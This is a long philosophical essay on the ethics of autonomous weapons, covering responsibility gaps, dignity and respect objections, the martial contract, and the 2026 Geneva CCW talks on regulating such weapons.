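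The army may also use machines more freely than soldiers. If it replaced one checkpoint where soldiers wrongly killed five people with three where machines wrongly killed two each, six people would die instead of five. Simpson and Müller would count all six, because they compare the risks from whole military operations, but a test of the machine's accuracy would not reveal the problem. An army's regulators also have less reason to keep the machines safe than a council has to keep a dam safe, because the council normally answers to the people who live below the dam, while the regulators do not answer to enemy civilians.

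Simpson and Müller's position is "Regulate; don't ban". They want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing, and international bodies to hold badly governed states to account. But they say they have defended only two necessary conditions for using robots justly, and leave open whether other objections, such as that the weapons make going to war more tempting, might still rule them out.

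### What a commander controls

A licensing scheme still leaves the officer's position unclear. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that Sparrow overlooks something the officer does control. In his version of the bombed column, the officer orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone misidentifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets.

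Under Himmelreich's strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if he could give an order with which the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and without which it would occur in none of them. The officer therefore does not control whether the drone bombs that particular column, because in a slightly different situation it would have bombed something else or nothing. But he does control whether there is a drone in the region that might bomb someone. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but we do not excuse him for that reason.

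The killer wants someone to die, so Himmelreich also describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk. The climber and one of the rangers die. The commander may not deserve any blame, but he has to answer for his decision, and he may owe the families an apology.

This largely resolves Sparrow's dilemma, because it is fair to make an officer explain a risk he chose to take, even if it would be unfair to punish him for the result. But it gives the victims less than Sparrow thought they deserved. The officer could tell a farmer's widow why he used a machine on that road and how many wrongful deaths he expected, but not why the machine mistook her husband's pipe for a rocket launcher. A soldier who had made that mistake could at least try to explain it. Himmelreich accepts that the officer is responsible for taking the risk but not for the particular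 death.

Himmelreich thinks the same reasoning covers machines that deliberately kill surrendering soldiers, as in Sparrow's original case, because any commander can foresee that a weapon may go wrong, and tests will show roughly how often. This is convincing for ordinary misidentification. But an officer who knows that a drone sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank does not therefore foresee that it will bomb surrendering soldiers to frighten their comrades. If no test had ever shown such behaviour, it would be more reasonable to question the people who designed the tests than the officer.

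### Shared responsibility and the human override

The philosopher Seumas Miller, in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), holds that politicians and commanders who use a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the wrongful deaths that result. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. Miller illustrates shared responsibility with a drone strike on a man laying a bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

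Miller concludes that there is no moral gap, though there may be a legal one, since the law may not make any of these people liable. An army can respond by changing people's duties. For example, it could require a named officer to review the machine's errors every week and withdraw the machine if the error rate rose above the permitted level. If she neglected this duty and the machine killed a farmer, she would be to blame, although nobody would have been before. The duty would also give her a reason to keep the error rate down.

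In a journal article later that year, Miller (2025) nevertheless argues for prohibiting weapons that nobody can override once active. He finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. He would permit some supervised weapons under strict conditions. His example is a warship under attack from many crewed aircraft, with no civilians nearby. The weapon selects targets and fires after a short delay, during which an operator can stop it.

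Sparrow suggested in 2007 that human supervision might fail because the enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor, and because combat may become too fast for people to follow. An operator with three seconds to check forty targets can stop the system, but he can hardly judge whether he should. Blaming him for not stopping it would be as unfair as blaming the officer in Sparrow's dilemma. The people who chose the three-second limit would be more to blame.

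Miller denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, so his prohibition has to rest on other grounds. He believes that machines will probably never match the judgement of competent soldiers, and that the morality of a principle cannot be a machine's reason for following it. The equality assumption sets the first point aside, and the second is close to the right-reasons argument.

### Nobody to praise

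Purves, Jenkins and Strawser point out that if machines decided as well as soldiers but no better, there might also be nobody to praise for what the machines did well. Suppose a machine drives between a gunman and a school bus, and the gunman destroys it. A soldier who did this would get a medal. Purves and his colleagues consider this gap much less serious than Sparrow's, and wonder whether we treat praise and blame differently or are inconsistent about whether machines are agents.

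A fairly simple explanation for the difference is that a wrongful death gives the victim's family a claim to an explanation, an apology and perhaps money, whereas nobody has a comparable complaint if a good deed goes unpraised. If this is why responsibility gaps trouble us, an army can do much to put things right without finding anyone who deserves punishment. Some families will also want to see a guilty person suffer, and the army cannot give them that if nobody is guilty.

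An officer whose machine stopped 100 attackers would probably accept the medal himself, and he might deserve it if he had chosen the machine well and supervised it carefully. By the same reasoning, he would deserve blame if his carelessness killed innocent people. If he took every reasonable care and the machine still wrongly killed two travellers, he would not deserve blame, but he should have to explain to their families why he sent it.

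## An enemy killed by a machine: respect, dignity and what soldiers consent to

Several philosophers think that an army wrongs men like the 100 attackers on the road into town by killing them with a machine. Unlike the families of the travellers whom a machine wrongly kills, these men seem to have no complaint. Each was a lawful target, the machine identified him correctly, and the patrol would have shot him too. If the philosophers are right, the case against autonomous weapons is much stronger than the right-reasons argument made it look, because that argument did not clearly explain what complaint a lawful target could have.

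### Sparrow's argument from Nagel

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow builds on Nagel's view that even war is a relation between persons, so whatever we intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject". That is, it must express an attitude to him that he can recognise. Sparrow thinks a soldier who applies the principle of distinction meets this demand. Before firing, the soldier considers whether the man in front of him might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges that the man is the kind of being who has rights.

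An autonomous weapon that chooses its own target is not a person, and the officer who launched it never considered the particular man it attacks. Sparrow concludes that in a fundamental sense no one decides whether the man should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful however reliably the machine tells fighters from civilians.

Nagel's demand that a victim recognise his attacker's attitude towards him is hard to meet literally. A sniper's victim can't do so, since he is dead before he hears the shot. If the victim need only be able in principle to understand why he was attacked, a man whom a machine shoots on the road can also understand that it was because he was attacking the town. Skerker and colleagues read Nagel in roughly this way. They think an army respects a man if it attacks him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and a good enough machine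 could attack people only for such choices.

Sparrow sees another difficulty with his argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relation that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people she means to kill, and she need not know who they are. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows whom it will hit. When engineers lay a mine, it may not yet be settled whom it will kill. If people can use these weapons and still respect those they kill, it seems they can do the same with autonomous weapons.

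He acknowledges, however, that many people are uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison could count against those weapons instead of in favour of the new ones. He also argues that the more an army praises its machine for making complex decisions unaided, the harder it is to believe that the officer's intention extends to the person it kills. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency.

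### Respect as a matter of custom

If the machine is a tool, Sparrow's argument has to rest on convention. What counts as treating a prisoner humanely or desecrating a corpse depends partly on what people at the time regard as respectful. Nearly everyone thinks mutilating an enemy's corpse is a crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Sparrow says that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses similar contempt, and that this shared feeling helps make it true.

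He can also use the convention to answer those who point out that a man hit by a Hellfire missile dies the same way whether the missile came from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. If the autonomous aircraft is the officer's means of killing, we have to judge the aircraft as well as the missile it fires.

Machines deciding as well as humans would not refute this argument, but a change in how people see them could. If people came to think of the machines as careful, sending one might express no more contempt than firing a cruise missile does. Some of the present revulsion may also come from the belief that machines will shoot the wrong people, and that part would have no basis if the machines decided as well as humans. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes his case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

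A convention also has to be shared. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) points out that China's written submissions to the UN's expert group included essentially all the objections in a Red Cross report except the one about dignity. That omission is weak evidence of what Chinese people feel. But if people on the other side of a war did not feel insulted, that would matter more here than in most moral arguments, because on this account the feeling is part of what creates the duty.

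An army gives up almost nothing by respecting a corpse, but people may die if it keeps its machines at home. If the machine on the road would wrongly kill three fewer travellers than the patrol, an army that used the patrol out of respect for the 100 attackers would let three innocent people die to avoid an insulting gesture. The insult matters, but hardly enough to justify three deaths. The argument from convention is strongest when the machine saves nobody.

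### Missiles, napalm and Sparrow's rejoinder

Jenkins and Purves replied to Sparrow in 2016. According to Brand's *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* (2023), they objected that his reasoning would also rule out cruise missiles and long-range artillery, and that war would become far deadlier if armies had to fight at close quarters. The comparison with missiles is again more persuasive for a ridge that holds only enemy fighters than for a checkpoint.

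They also argued that autonomous weapons could be more respectful than ordinary ones by Nagel's standard. Nagel condemned armies that try to defeat their enemy by attacking the everyday life of his countrymen instead of his military strength, and nobody could accuse an army of that if its machines never harmed a civilian.

Sparrow answered that a weapon can be evil in itself, even if it spares civilians, because using it fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people it is aimed at and adds to the horror of war. This seems right, though incomplete. An army that spares a farmer shows respect for the farmer, but not for the attacker standing next to him.

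Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced. They argue that the other methods people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas, napalm and starvation, are cruel to their victims, while an autonomous weapon need not cause more pain than a rifle. That is a fair point about weapons, but they overlook Sparrow's example of the corpse, which suggests that an army can disrespect an enemy without hurting him.

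Sparrow also insisted in his rejoinder that the robot's agency would make it implausible to say that the officer who launched it had killed anyone. This argument faces a dilemma. If the robot is not a full moral agent, it is doubtful that it can break the connection between the officer and the man who dies. If it is a full moral agent, it can presumably acknowledge the man's humanity itself.

### The martial contract

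Skerker, Purves and Jenkins agree with Sparrow that something is wrong when a killer cannot acknowledge its victim's humanity, but they think he has not identified what. In 2020 they argued that such a killing breaks a "martial contract" between soldiers.

The explanation starts from everyone's duty to help protect other people's rights, and therefore to support the institutions that do so, including foreign ones. Supporting them includes giving up certain claims against their officials. A police officer abroad who lawfully orders a tourist to leave a square does not wrong her, because she has given up her claim not to be given such orders. Similarly, each soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and follow the rules of war, because those soldiers could not otherwise protect their own people. They give up the same claim against him.

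A soldier gives up his claim not to be killed only to certain people and on certain terms. If he waived his right to life altogether, anybody could kill him without wronging him. An enemy who shoots him wantonly or makes him suffer needlessly still wrongs him, and so does an irregular fighter who kills him without being entitled to fight.

Skerker and his colleagues argue that a soldier can give up this claim only to someone capable of having duties. A permission leaves its holder free to choose whether to act, so only a being that could also be forbidden to act can have one. Such a being, they say, must understand that moral rules differ in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties, which requires appreciating what a life is worth to the person living it. People learn this from having projects of their own and from knowing that they will die. A machine has no such experience, so it is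 less able to appreciate the worth of a life than a sociopath, who at least values his own.

An officer who sends a machine therefore passes on a permission to something that cannot hold one. Skerker and his colleagues compare her to an accountant who is allowed to see a client's private papers and sends them to another firm. They conclude that everyone an autonomous weapon attacks is an illegitimate target. A wounded volunteer has good reason to resent an officer who set a machine on him, but not an enemy soldier who shot him.

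On this view, the patrol violates nobody's rights when it kills the 100 attackers, but a machine that kills the same men violates the rights of all 100. The argument also avoids Young's complaint that real soldiers often have bad motives, because, like Eggert's view, it depends on the capacity to act for moral reasons. The corporal who fires in anger therefore still keeps to the contract.

Some readers will think this is backwards. It is hard to believe that a man is wronged when a machine kills him because it correctly recognised him as an attacker, but not when a soldier kills him out of hatred for his people. Skerker and his colleagues could reply that hatred is objectionable for other reasons. But their contract was supposed to explain when one fighter disrespects another, and hatred is a central case of disrespect.

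They do not claim to have settled whether using the weapons is permissible, or whether such rights outweigh the lives that machines might save. They mainly want to explain why so many people find the idea of being hunted by a robot grotesque. (One of the three admits to having no greater aversion to death by robot than to death by terrorist.)

### Whether the terms exclude machines

No soldier has signed this contract, but its defenders say we can "model" soldiers as having agreed to it. They leave conscripts for a separate argument. Reasoning from imaginary agreements is common and legitimate in philosophy, but such an agreement binds people only if they would have had good reason to accept its terms. So we should ask what terms soldiers would have reason to accept.

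Suppose two armies of 1,000 soldiers each expect to lose 100 in a coming war. A proposed rule would let each army replace half its soldiers with machines that decide equally well, while the remaining soldiers face the same risk as before. Each army would then expect to lose 50 soldiers. A soldier who did not yet know whether he would be sent would face a risk of 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10. Most soldiers would surely accept the rule. If only one army could afford the machines, the other would object, but it would also object if its enemy had better aircraft, and few people think better aircraft break the contract.

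Skerker and his colleagues could say that these benefits are beside the point, because a machine is not the kind of thing a soldier can give up a right to. But the soldier could instead give the enemy's officers permission to kill him by any means that the rules of war allow. The accountant example seems to support this. Her client has not agreed to let her send the papers to another firm, so she may not do it. If the client agreed to that, or to having a computer program sort the papers, there would be no complaint.

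It is also odd to ask whether the machine has permission to kill the enemy soldier. If the machine cannot have duties, it never had a duty not to kill him, so he never had a claim against it. His claims were always against people. We need to know how much he has permitted those people to do, which we cannot learn by studying the machine.

Skerker and his colleagues reply that the officer's permission covers only the people she targets herself, and that she does not target the people an autonomous weapon selects. This is plausible at a checkpoint, but they still have to show that soldiers would insist on a permission that narrow. A soldier might well insist on it if he expected machines to decide badly, but it is less clear what he would gain if he expected them to decide as well as his human enemies.

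Revisionists don't need a contract, since they hold that an attacker's own wrongdoing makes him liable to be killed. Suppose a gunman runs towards a school, and an automatic security gate closes on him and kills him. If killing him was necessary, neither the gate nor the people who installed it seem to have wronged him, even though the gate can't understand what a life is worth. On the revisionist view, the attackers on the road can't complain about being killed by a machine either.

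The paper considers a different objection, that a machine able to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage must appreciate the value of life, and so could receive the right after all. Its reply is that the machine might equal soldiers overall by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, even if its moral capacities were worse. This works if equality means making the same number of errors. But if the machine reaches the same verdict as the patrol in every case, it isn't making up for poor moral judgement with good eyesight. The reply would then have to be that a machine can get every moral question right without grasping why the answers matter. That may be true, but it depends again on whether responding to moral reasons requires feeling.

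### Brand on reciprocity

Joshua Brand thinks that earlier critics' objections might not apply to better machines. If the problem is that machines cannot now recognise a person's value, engineers might one day fix that. He wants an objection that would hold whatever engineers achieve, and he looks for it in the relation between the machine and the person instead of in how the machine perceives the person.

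Brand starts from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's Kantian idea that a moral duty must have authority over everyone. A civilian in a war zone can demand that soldiers recognise her as a bystander and spare her, but she must then concede that the soldier could demand the same of her if they changed places. Brand infers that the two must be the same kind of being, which he calls constitutive symmetry, because otherwise they could not change places even in imagination. A machine will never be concerned with its own mortality as we are, so he concludes that it can never share our duties and has no place among those who fight under *jus in bello*.

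This argument is designed to hold even if machines decide as well as humans, but it relies heavily on mortality. A soldier who could not die, or who no longer cared whether he did, would surely still have a duty not to shoot civilians, and they could demand that he keep it. We can also have duties to people with whom we can't change places, such as babies, who can't reciprocate.

Brand may be right that machines cannot share our duties, but neither can a rifle. The force of the objection again depends on whether the machine has replaced the soldier or is something the soldier uses. The officer who launches it is mortal and can imagine being in the enemy's place on the road.

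Brand replies to Jenkins and Purves's worry about missiles by citing a Canadian-led UN study. He says it found that wars have become less deadly because of smaller-scale fighting and better health care, not mainly because of long-range artillery. If this is right, giving up such weapons might not make war deadlier. But the finding does not show that a missile respects its target any more than an autonomous weapon does. Brand seems willing to accept that other weapons may also be wrong. That is consistent, but it makes his objection much less specific to machines.

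### Death by algorithm

Lawyers and campaigners more often express the objection in terms of human dignity. Heyns (2017) writes of "death by algorithm" and thinks it challenges assumptions throughout our ethical, legal and religious systems. The phrase suggests that a machine treats a person as data points to be processed. This is disturbing, but we need to know why it is worse than being killed by a gunner who sees only a dot on a map.

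Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* finds that those who want to ban the weapons on grounds of dignity have not agreed on why the weapons violate it. Dignity is a contested idea and hard to apply, and they have struggled to name a feature that is present in every use of the weapons and absent from all other killing. Lim (2019) argues that the capacity for emotion cannot be the morally relevant difference. Skerker and his colleagues admit that soldiers who have seen a lot of combat may kill without feeling much, and few people think these soldiers' victims die with less dignity than those of a nervous recruit.

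In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) considers several attempts to find a moral difference between being killed by a machine and being killed by a person, and thinks they all fail. One is the argument that a machine should not decide who lives and who dies. He replies that the programmer decides that the machine will attack enemy combatants, and the machine only chooses which ones. He thinks this choice is no more offensive than chance. When a mortar crew fires at enemy positions, we may never know why the shell killed one man and not the man beside him, except that he was in the wrong place.

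This is convincing in the case of the ridge, but on the road into town the machine also has to decide who is a combatant, and that decision is not much like the fall of a shell. Leveringhaus doubts that machines can make it, and grants that ability only for the sake of argument.

Another suggestion is that the killer ought to appreciate the value of life, perhaps because he risks his own. Leveringhaus responds that NATO pilots in the Kosovo war bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet and flew home without seeing their targets. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Skerker and his colleagues would reply, correctly, that the pilots were at least capable of thinking about it. But if a pilot never does so, it is not obvious how the capacity alone preserves the dignity of the people he bombs.

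Leveringhaus also considers whether killing by machine might be cruel, in the way that burning a man with a flamethrower is cruel when a bullet would stop him. He concludes that this depends on the weapon the machine uses. Using a flamethrower in those circumstances would be repugnant whether a robot or a soldier did it.

The Strategy Bridge remarks that violations of dignity would often be invisible in practice. A soldier's family might never learn whether a pilot or a program chose him as a target. There could still be a violation, since a person can be wronged in secret, for instance by someone reading his letters. But the secrecy makes it harder to explain the wrong by what the victim experiences or by any message the attack conveys to him.

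### The soldier who might not fire

Leveringhaus's own argument does not mention dignity. A soldier can refuse an order to kill, and many soldiers have held their fire when they were entitled to shoot. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way without supervision, nobody can change his mind and stop it. Leveringhaus does not think enemy combatants have a right to mercy. But even a permissible killing is rarely desirable, and he thinks something is lost when pity can no longer prevent it.

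Suppose that only eight of the forty fighters on the ridge surrender, and that the platoon kills thirty of the others. It could lawfully kill the last two, but they are crouching behind a wall with their hands over their ears, and none of the soldiers can bring themselves to shoot them. A machine constrained only by the law would kill all thirty-two. To decide as well as the platoon in every respect, it must spare those two men.

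This argument works only if deciding as well as humans means obeying the rules as well as they do. If it means making the same decisions, the machine would spare the same people soldiers would, whether or not it feels mercy. Designers would probably find it easier to build a machine that only follows the rules, and armies might prefer one, so the argument is a reasonable warning about real weapons even if it does not apply to the ideal one. Leveringhaus treats the argument as raising the standard that machines must meet, and allows that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

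### Heller's complaint about "the human"

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that nearly all these critics imagine a soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by anger or fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, least of all in combat. Heller also objects that critics who appeal to duties and dignity would forbid the machines even if they caused fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering among combatants.

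The criticism is a good reply to the claim that soldiers kill with solemn regard for the enemy's humanity, but it is weak against the martial contract, which requires only that soldiers be capable of such regard.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) make a similar point in their published response, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They say they know of no criticism that depends on humans being mostly good in war. They object that killing has a moral meaning a machine cannot understand, and that the machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still knows what it is to kill someone. They add that the laws of war were written for flawed human beings, and that it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness.

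Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that his standard is only relative. Under it, a state may use a machine in a given kind of fighting if it can show that the machine would follow the law at least as well as soldiers. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. He asks what the moral argument against using a machine would be if its unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable errors.

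Sparrow argued in 2016 that an army that kills two civilians through malice or negligence for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by pointing out that other armies kill three. Soldiers are free not to do such things, so we may demand that they never do them. This is right about malice and negligence, but nobody demands that soldiers never make an honest mistake. If we send soldiers to a checkpoint knowing that they will make some honest mistakes, it is hard to see why we may not send a machine that makes no more.

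Heller asks whether his critics reject any comparison of humans and machines or only doubt that the machines will do better. He thinks good evidence should change the doubters' minds, and he supposes it would persuade Sparrow, whom he calls a "soft" deontologist. But Sparrow wrote in 2016 that we need not wait to see the weapons' effects, because using them is itself disrespectful. Heller is also too hard on Leveringhaus, whom he accuses of rejecting the machines even if they saved lives. In 2022, at least, Leveringhaus allowed that they might save enough lives to justify their use.

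Much of the exchange is about how well machines will perform, which the equality assumption settles in Heller's favour. The assumption doesn't affect Schwarz and Renic's claim about understanding. But one of their own examples suggests that little of this understanding may remain when a person stays in charge. They describe operators of an American targeting system who could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If a man's dignity requires that someone understand what it means to kill him, human approval given that quickly does very little to protect it.

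### What the target would choose

Even if machines decided as well as humans, or better, that would not answer the objections from respect, the contract, reciprocity or dignity. But the first three depend on doubtful claims: that the machine and not the officer is the killer, that soldiers would refuse terms that made them safer, and that only mortal beings can share our duties. The arguments from dignity do not yet explain what is special about a machine. Sparrow's appeal to custom is the weakest objection, though it makes the fewest assumptions.

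One way to find out whether a killing disrespects a man is to ask what he would have chosen. Suppose a machine on the ridge would be slightly better than the platoon at noticing surrender, and so would kill twenty-eight of the forty fighters instead of thirty. Each fighter's risk of death would fall from 75 to 70 per cent, and most would probably choose to face the machine.

Sparrow distrusts arguments of this kind. He discusses a report that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, and argues that people who must choose between two threats have not freely consented to either. He is right that their preference does not justify attacking them. But if an army is already entitled to attack the fighters on the ridge, it only has to decide whether to send soldiers or machines, and it could hardly claim to respect the fighters by sending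 the one they would all have chosen to avoid.

If the machine and the platoon would kill the same thirty men, the fighters have no such reason to choose the machine. Some of them may hate the idea of being killed by a machine, just as a man may hate the idea of being buried without the rites of his religion. If an army could respect this wish without causing any more deaths, it would have a reason to do so.

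## The international rules discussed in 2026, and what the public objects to

In 2026 governments gave many reasons against autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva on rules for them, and a survey asked people in nine countries what they thought of military AI. Governments and voters do not argue from the equality assumption, but one can still ask whether each of their objections would hold if the machines decided as well as soldiers.

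### What governments agreed in Geneva

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. For three years a group of governmental experts worked on "elements of an instrument", provisions that states might later put into a treaty or a weaker instrument. The group adopted them on 4 September 2026, though some accounts give the 5th because the delegates stopped the clock and continued past midnight. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is non-binding.

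*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the group chair's summary of what the states had agreed. The states characterised the weapons and affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to them, with prohibitions and regulations that follow from it. They required control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. They listed measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, because people must be able to understand its use and likely effects. They also agreed measures on responsibility and accountability.

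The chair had put on record, as the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows, that the group's characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or its designers' purpose. A weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it pursues a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack chose, but it does count if they give it only a category and it finds the targets itself. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction, but it also classifies weapons by how operators are meant to use them. On the chair's reading, a weapon that can operate by itself is covered even if doctrine keeps a person in charge.

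Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. It no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

These cuts removed material that mattered to both sides of the philosophical argument. An objection that holds however well machines decide would most naturally have come under ethical considerations. An army would have to demonstrate reliability and predictability to show that its machine decides as well as soldiers do. Compliance with humanitarian law remains in the text. The text would do little to restrict a machine that complied as well as soldiers do, but states have not agreed on how to show this.

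The requirement of human control has the same basis. States agreed to it as a means of complying with the law, so if a machine complied just as well unsupervised, the stated reason for the requirement would no longer apply, even if the requirement remained in the text. Some states also interpret the requirement as demanding little. Türkiye stated for the record that it considers the references to control and human judgement to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

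The Review Conference ran from 16 November to early on Saturday the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts are to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

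Estimates of support for a treaty vary with who counts and what they count. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its members. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, which need not be binding. Campaigners counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty at the conference itself. These totals don't show the states' reasons. A government may want a treaty because it thinks machines decide badly, because it fears its neighbour's machines, or because it thinks no machine should kill.

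### Which grounds would lapse

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. Arkin makes the same argument, but Russia has an obvious interest in it. The UN General Assembly was more cautious in resolution 80/57. It recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians better in certain circumstances, and reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

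The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and it wanted the text to be flexible about how people exercise judgement. This preference is about who should make the rules and is not an objection to the weapons. The Pentagon's directive does not rule out machines that select human targets, so the United States already seems to consider it enough that a weapon performs well under a responsible commander.

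The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about an earlier draft, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after they have left.

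The ICRC gave three reasons for the ban on targeting people. First, it struggled to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on the wounded and on soldiers trying to surrender. Second, police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire, modify or misuse them.

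The ban would cover the machine on the road into town, the machine on the ridge, and probably the improved mine that spares villagers. It would allow a machine that destroys tanks, although a tank usually has several people in it and they may all die. Anyone who objects that machines kill without the right reasons should find this distinction puzzling. It makes good sense as a precaution against mistakes, because tanks are hardly ever civilian and do not look like shepherds. (One could also defend it on grounds of dignity, since the machine aims at the tank and not at the crew, but that was not among the ICRC's three reasons.)

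Campaigners for a treaty give both kinds of reason. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots listed concerns about unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability, and the director of Stop Killer Robots added human dignity. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had called for rules that "reject the automation of killing", which sounds like an objection to automated killing itself. The UN human rights office doubted that machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, and worried about accountability and about the weapons reaching criminals.

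| Ground for restricting the weapons | Who relies on it | If machines decided as well as soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| They may break the laws of war | September text, ICRC, campaigners, UN human rights office | Lapses |
| They may be biased against some groups | Campaigners | Lapses if the verdicts are the same, but may remain if only the error rates are |
| Nobody may answer for wrongful deaths | September text, campaigners, UN human rights office | Remains |
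| Police, criminals or terrorists may get them | ICRC, UN human rights office | Remains |
| Killing should not be automated | Stop Killer Robots | Remains |

Some objections are hard to classify. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) maintains that judging whether an attack is proportionate depends on values and on interpreting the situation. It says this requires human judgement, "which is unique", and that some human control is therefore indispensable. If "unique" means that machines judge proportionality worse, the objection fails once we assume that machines decide as well as humans. If it means that only a human verdict counts as the right kind of judgement, the objection remains, but it needs an argument much like the one about right reasons.

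The worry about misuse applies even if the machines decide as well as humans, though it is not an objection of principle. Suppose that 50 machines each guard a road, judge 1,000 people and wrongly kill three fewer than soldiers would, saving 150 lives in total. If thieves steal one machine, reprogram it and kill 200 people with it, the world would have been better off without the machines. Thieves would have much less use for a machine with a soldier's conscience that nobody could alter, but the ICRC expects people to modify the weapons.

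This reason could justify a treaty even if most uses of the weapons were permissible. Many drivers could safely exceed the speed limit, but it may still be a good limit. So a state can support a ban without believing that an officer who sends a well-tested machine up the ridge wrongs the men it kills. And even if the right-reasons argument is sound, a treaty might be unwise, because some states might cheat.

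Companies that supply AI to armies have to choose between the same grounds for limiting its use. In 2026 the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company, over limits the company wanted on military uses of its systems. If a developer keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons because they are not yet reliable, it has to reconsider whenever it releases a better one. It would not have to if its reason were that no machine should choose whom to kill.

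### What meaningful human control requires

Many who want new rules say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Wood (2026), a philosopher, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 when he asked the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted such control over individual attacks, but neither he nor his group explained in much detail what it involved. In the Geneva talks, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" replaced the phrase. Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

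The word "meaningful" is fairly clearly meant to exclude an operator who presses a button to release each weapon without understanding the machine or the situation. Such an operator is in the loop but controls very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) lists the usual demands on the operator, who must know how the machine is behaving, follow its behavior as it happens, be able to intervene if it errs, and bear responsibility for the result.

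Wood points out that a weapon with the human out of the loop cannot meet demands for real-time monitoring and intervention, so a rule that allows such weapons only under that kind of control allows none of them. He calls these versions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise" because their advocates present them as a condition for permissible use, though no such weapon could satisfy it. A campaigner who wants a ban can accept this, but she still has to argue for the ban, and pointing out that the weapons lack meaningful human control is not enough.

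Wood argues that people can control a machine through what they settle before they release it. His example is a thermostat that adjusts an office's temperature to keep its owner comfortable, and that the owner can set only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood thinks the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and failed in his duty by forgetting about the colleague. He argues that an officer likewise controls a weapon, and makes it carry out his will, by limiting what it may attack and under what conditions. Wood distinguishes weapons that extend a person's will in this way from weapons onto which a person offloads it.

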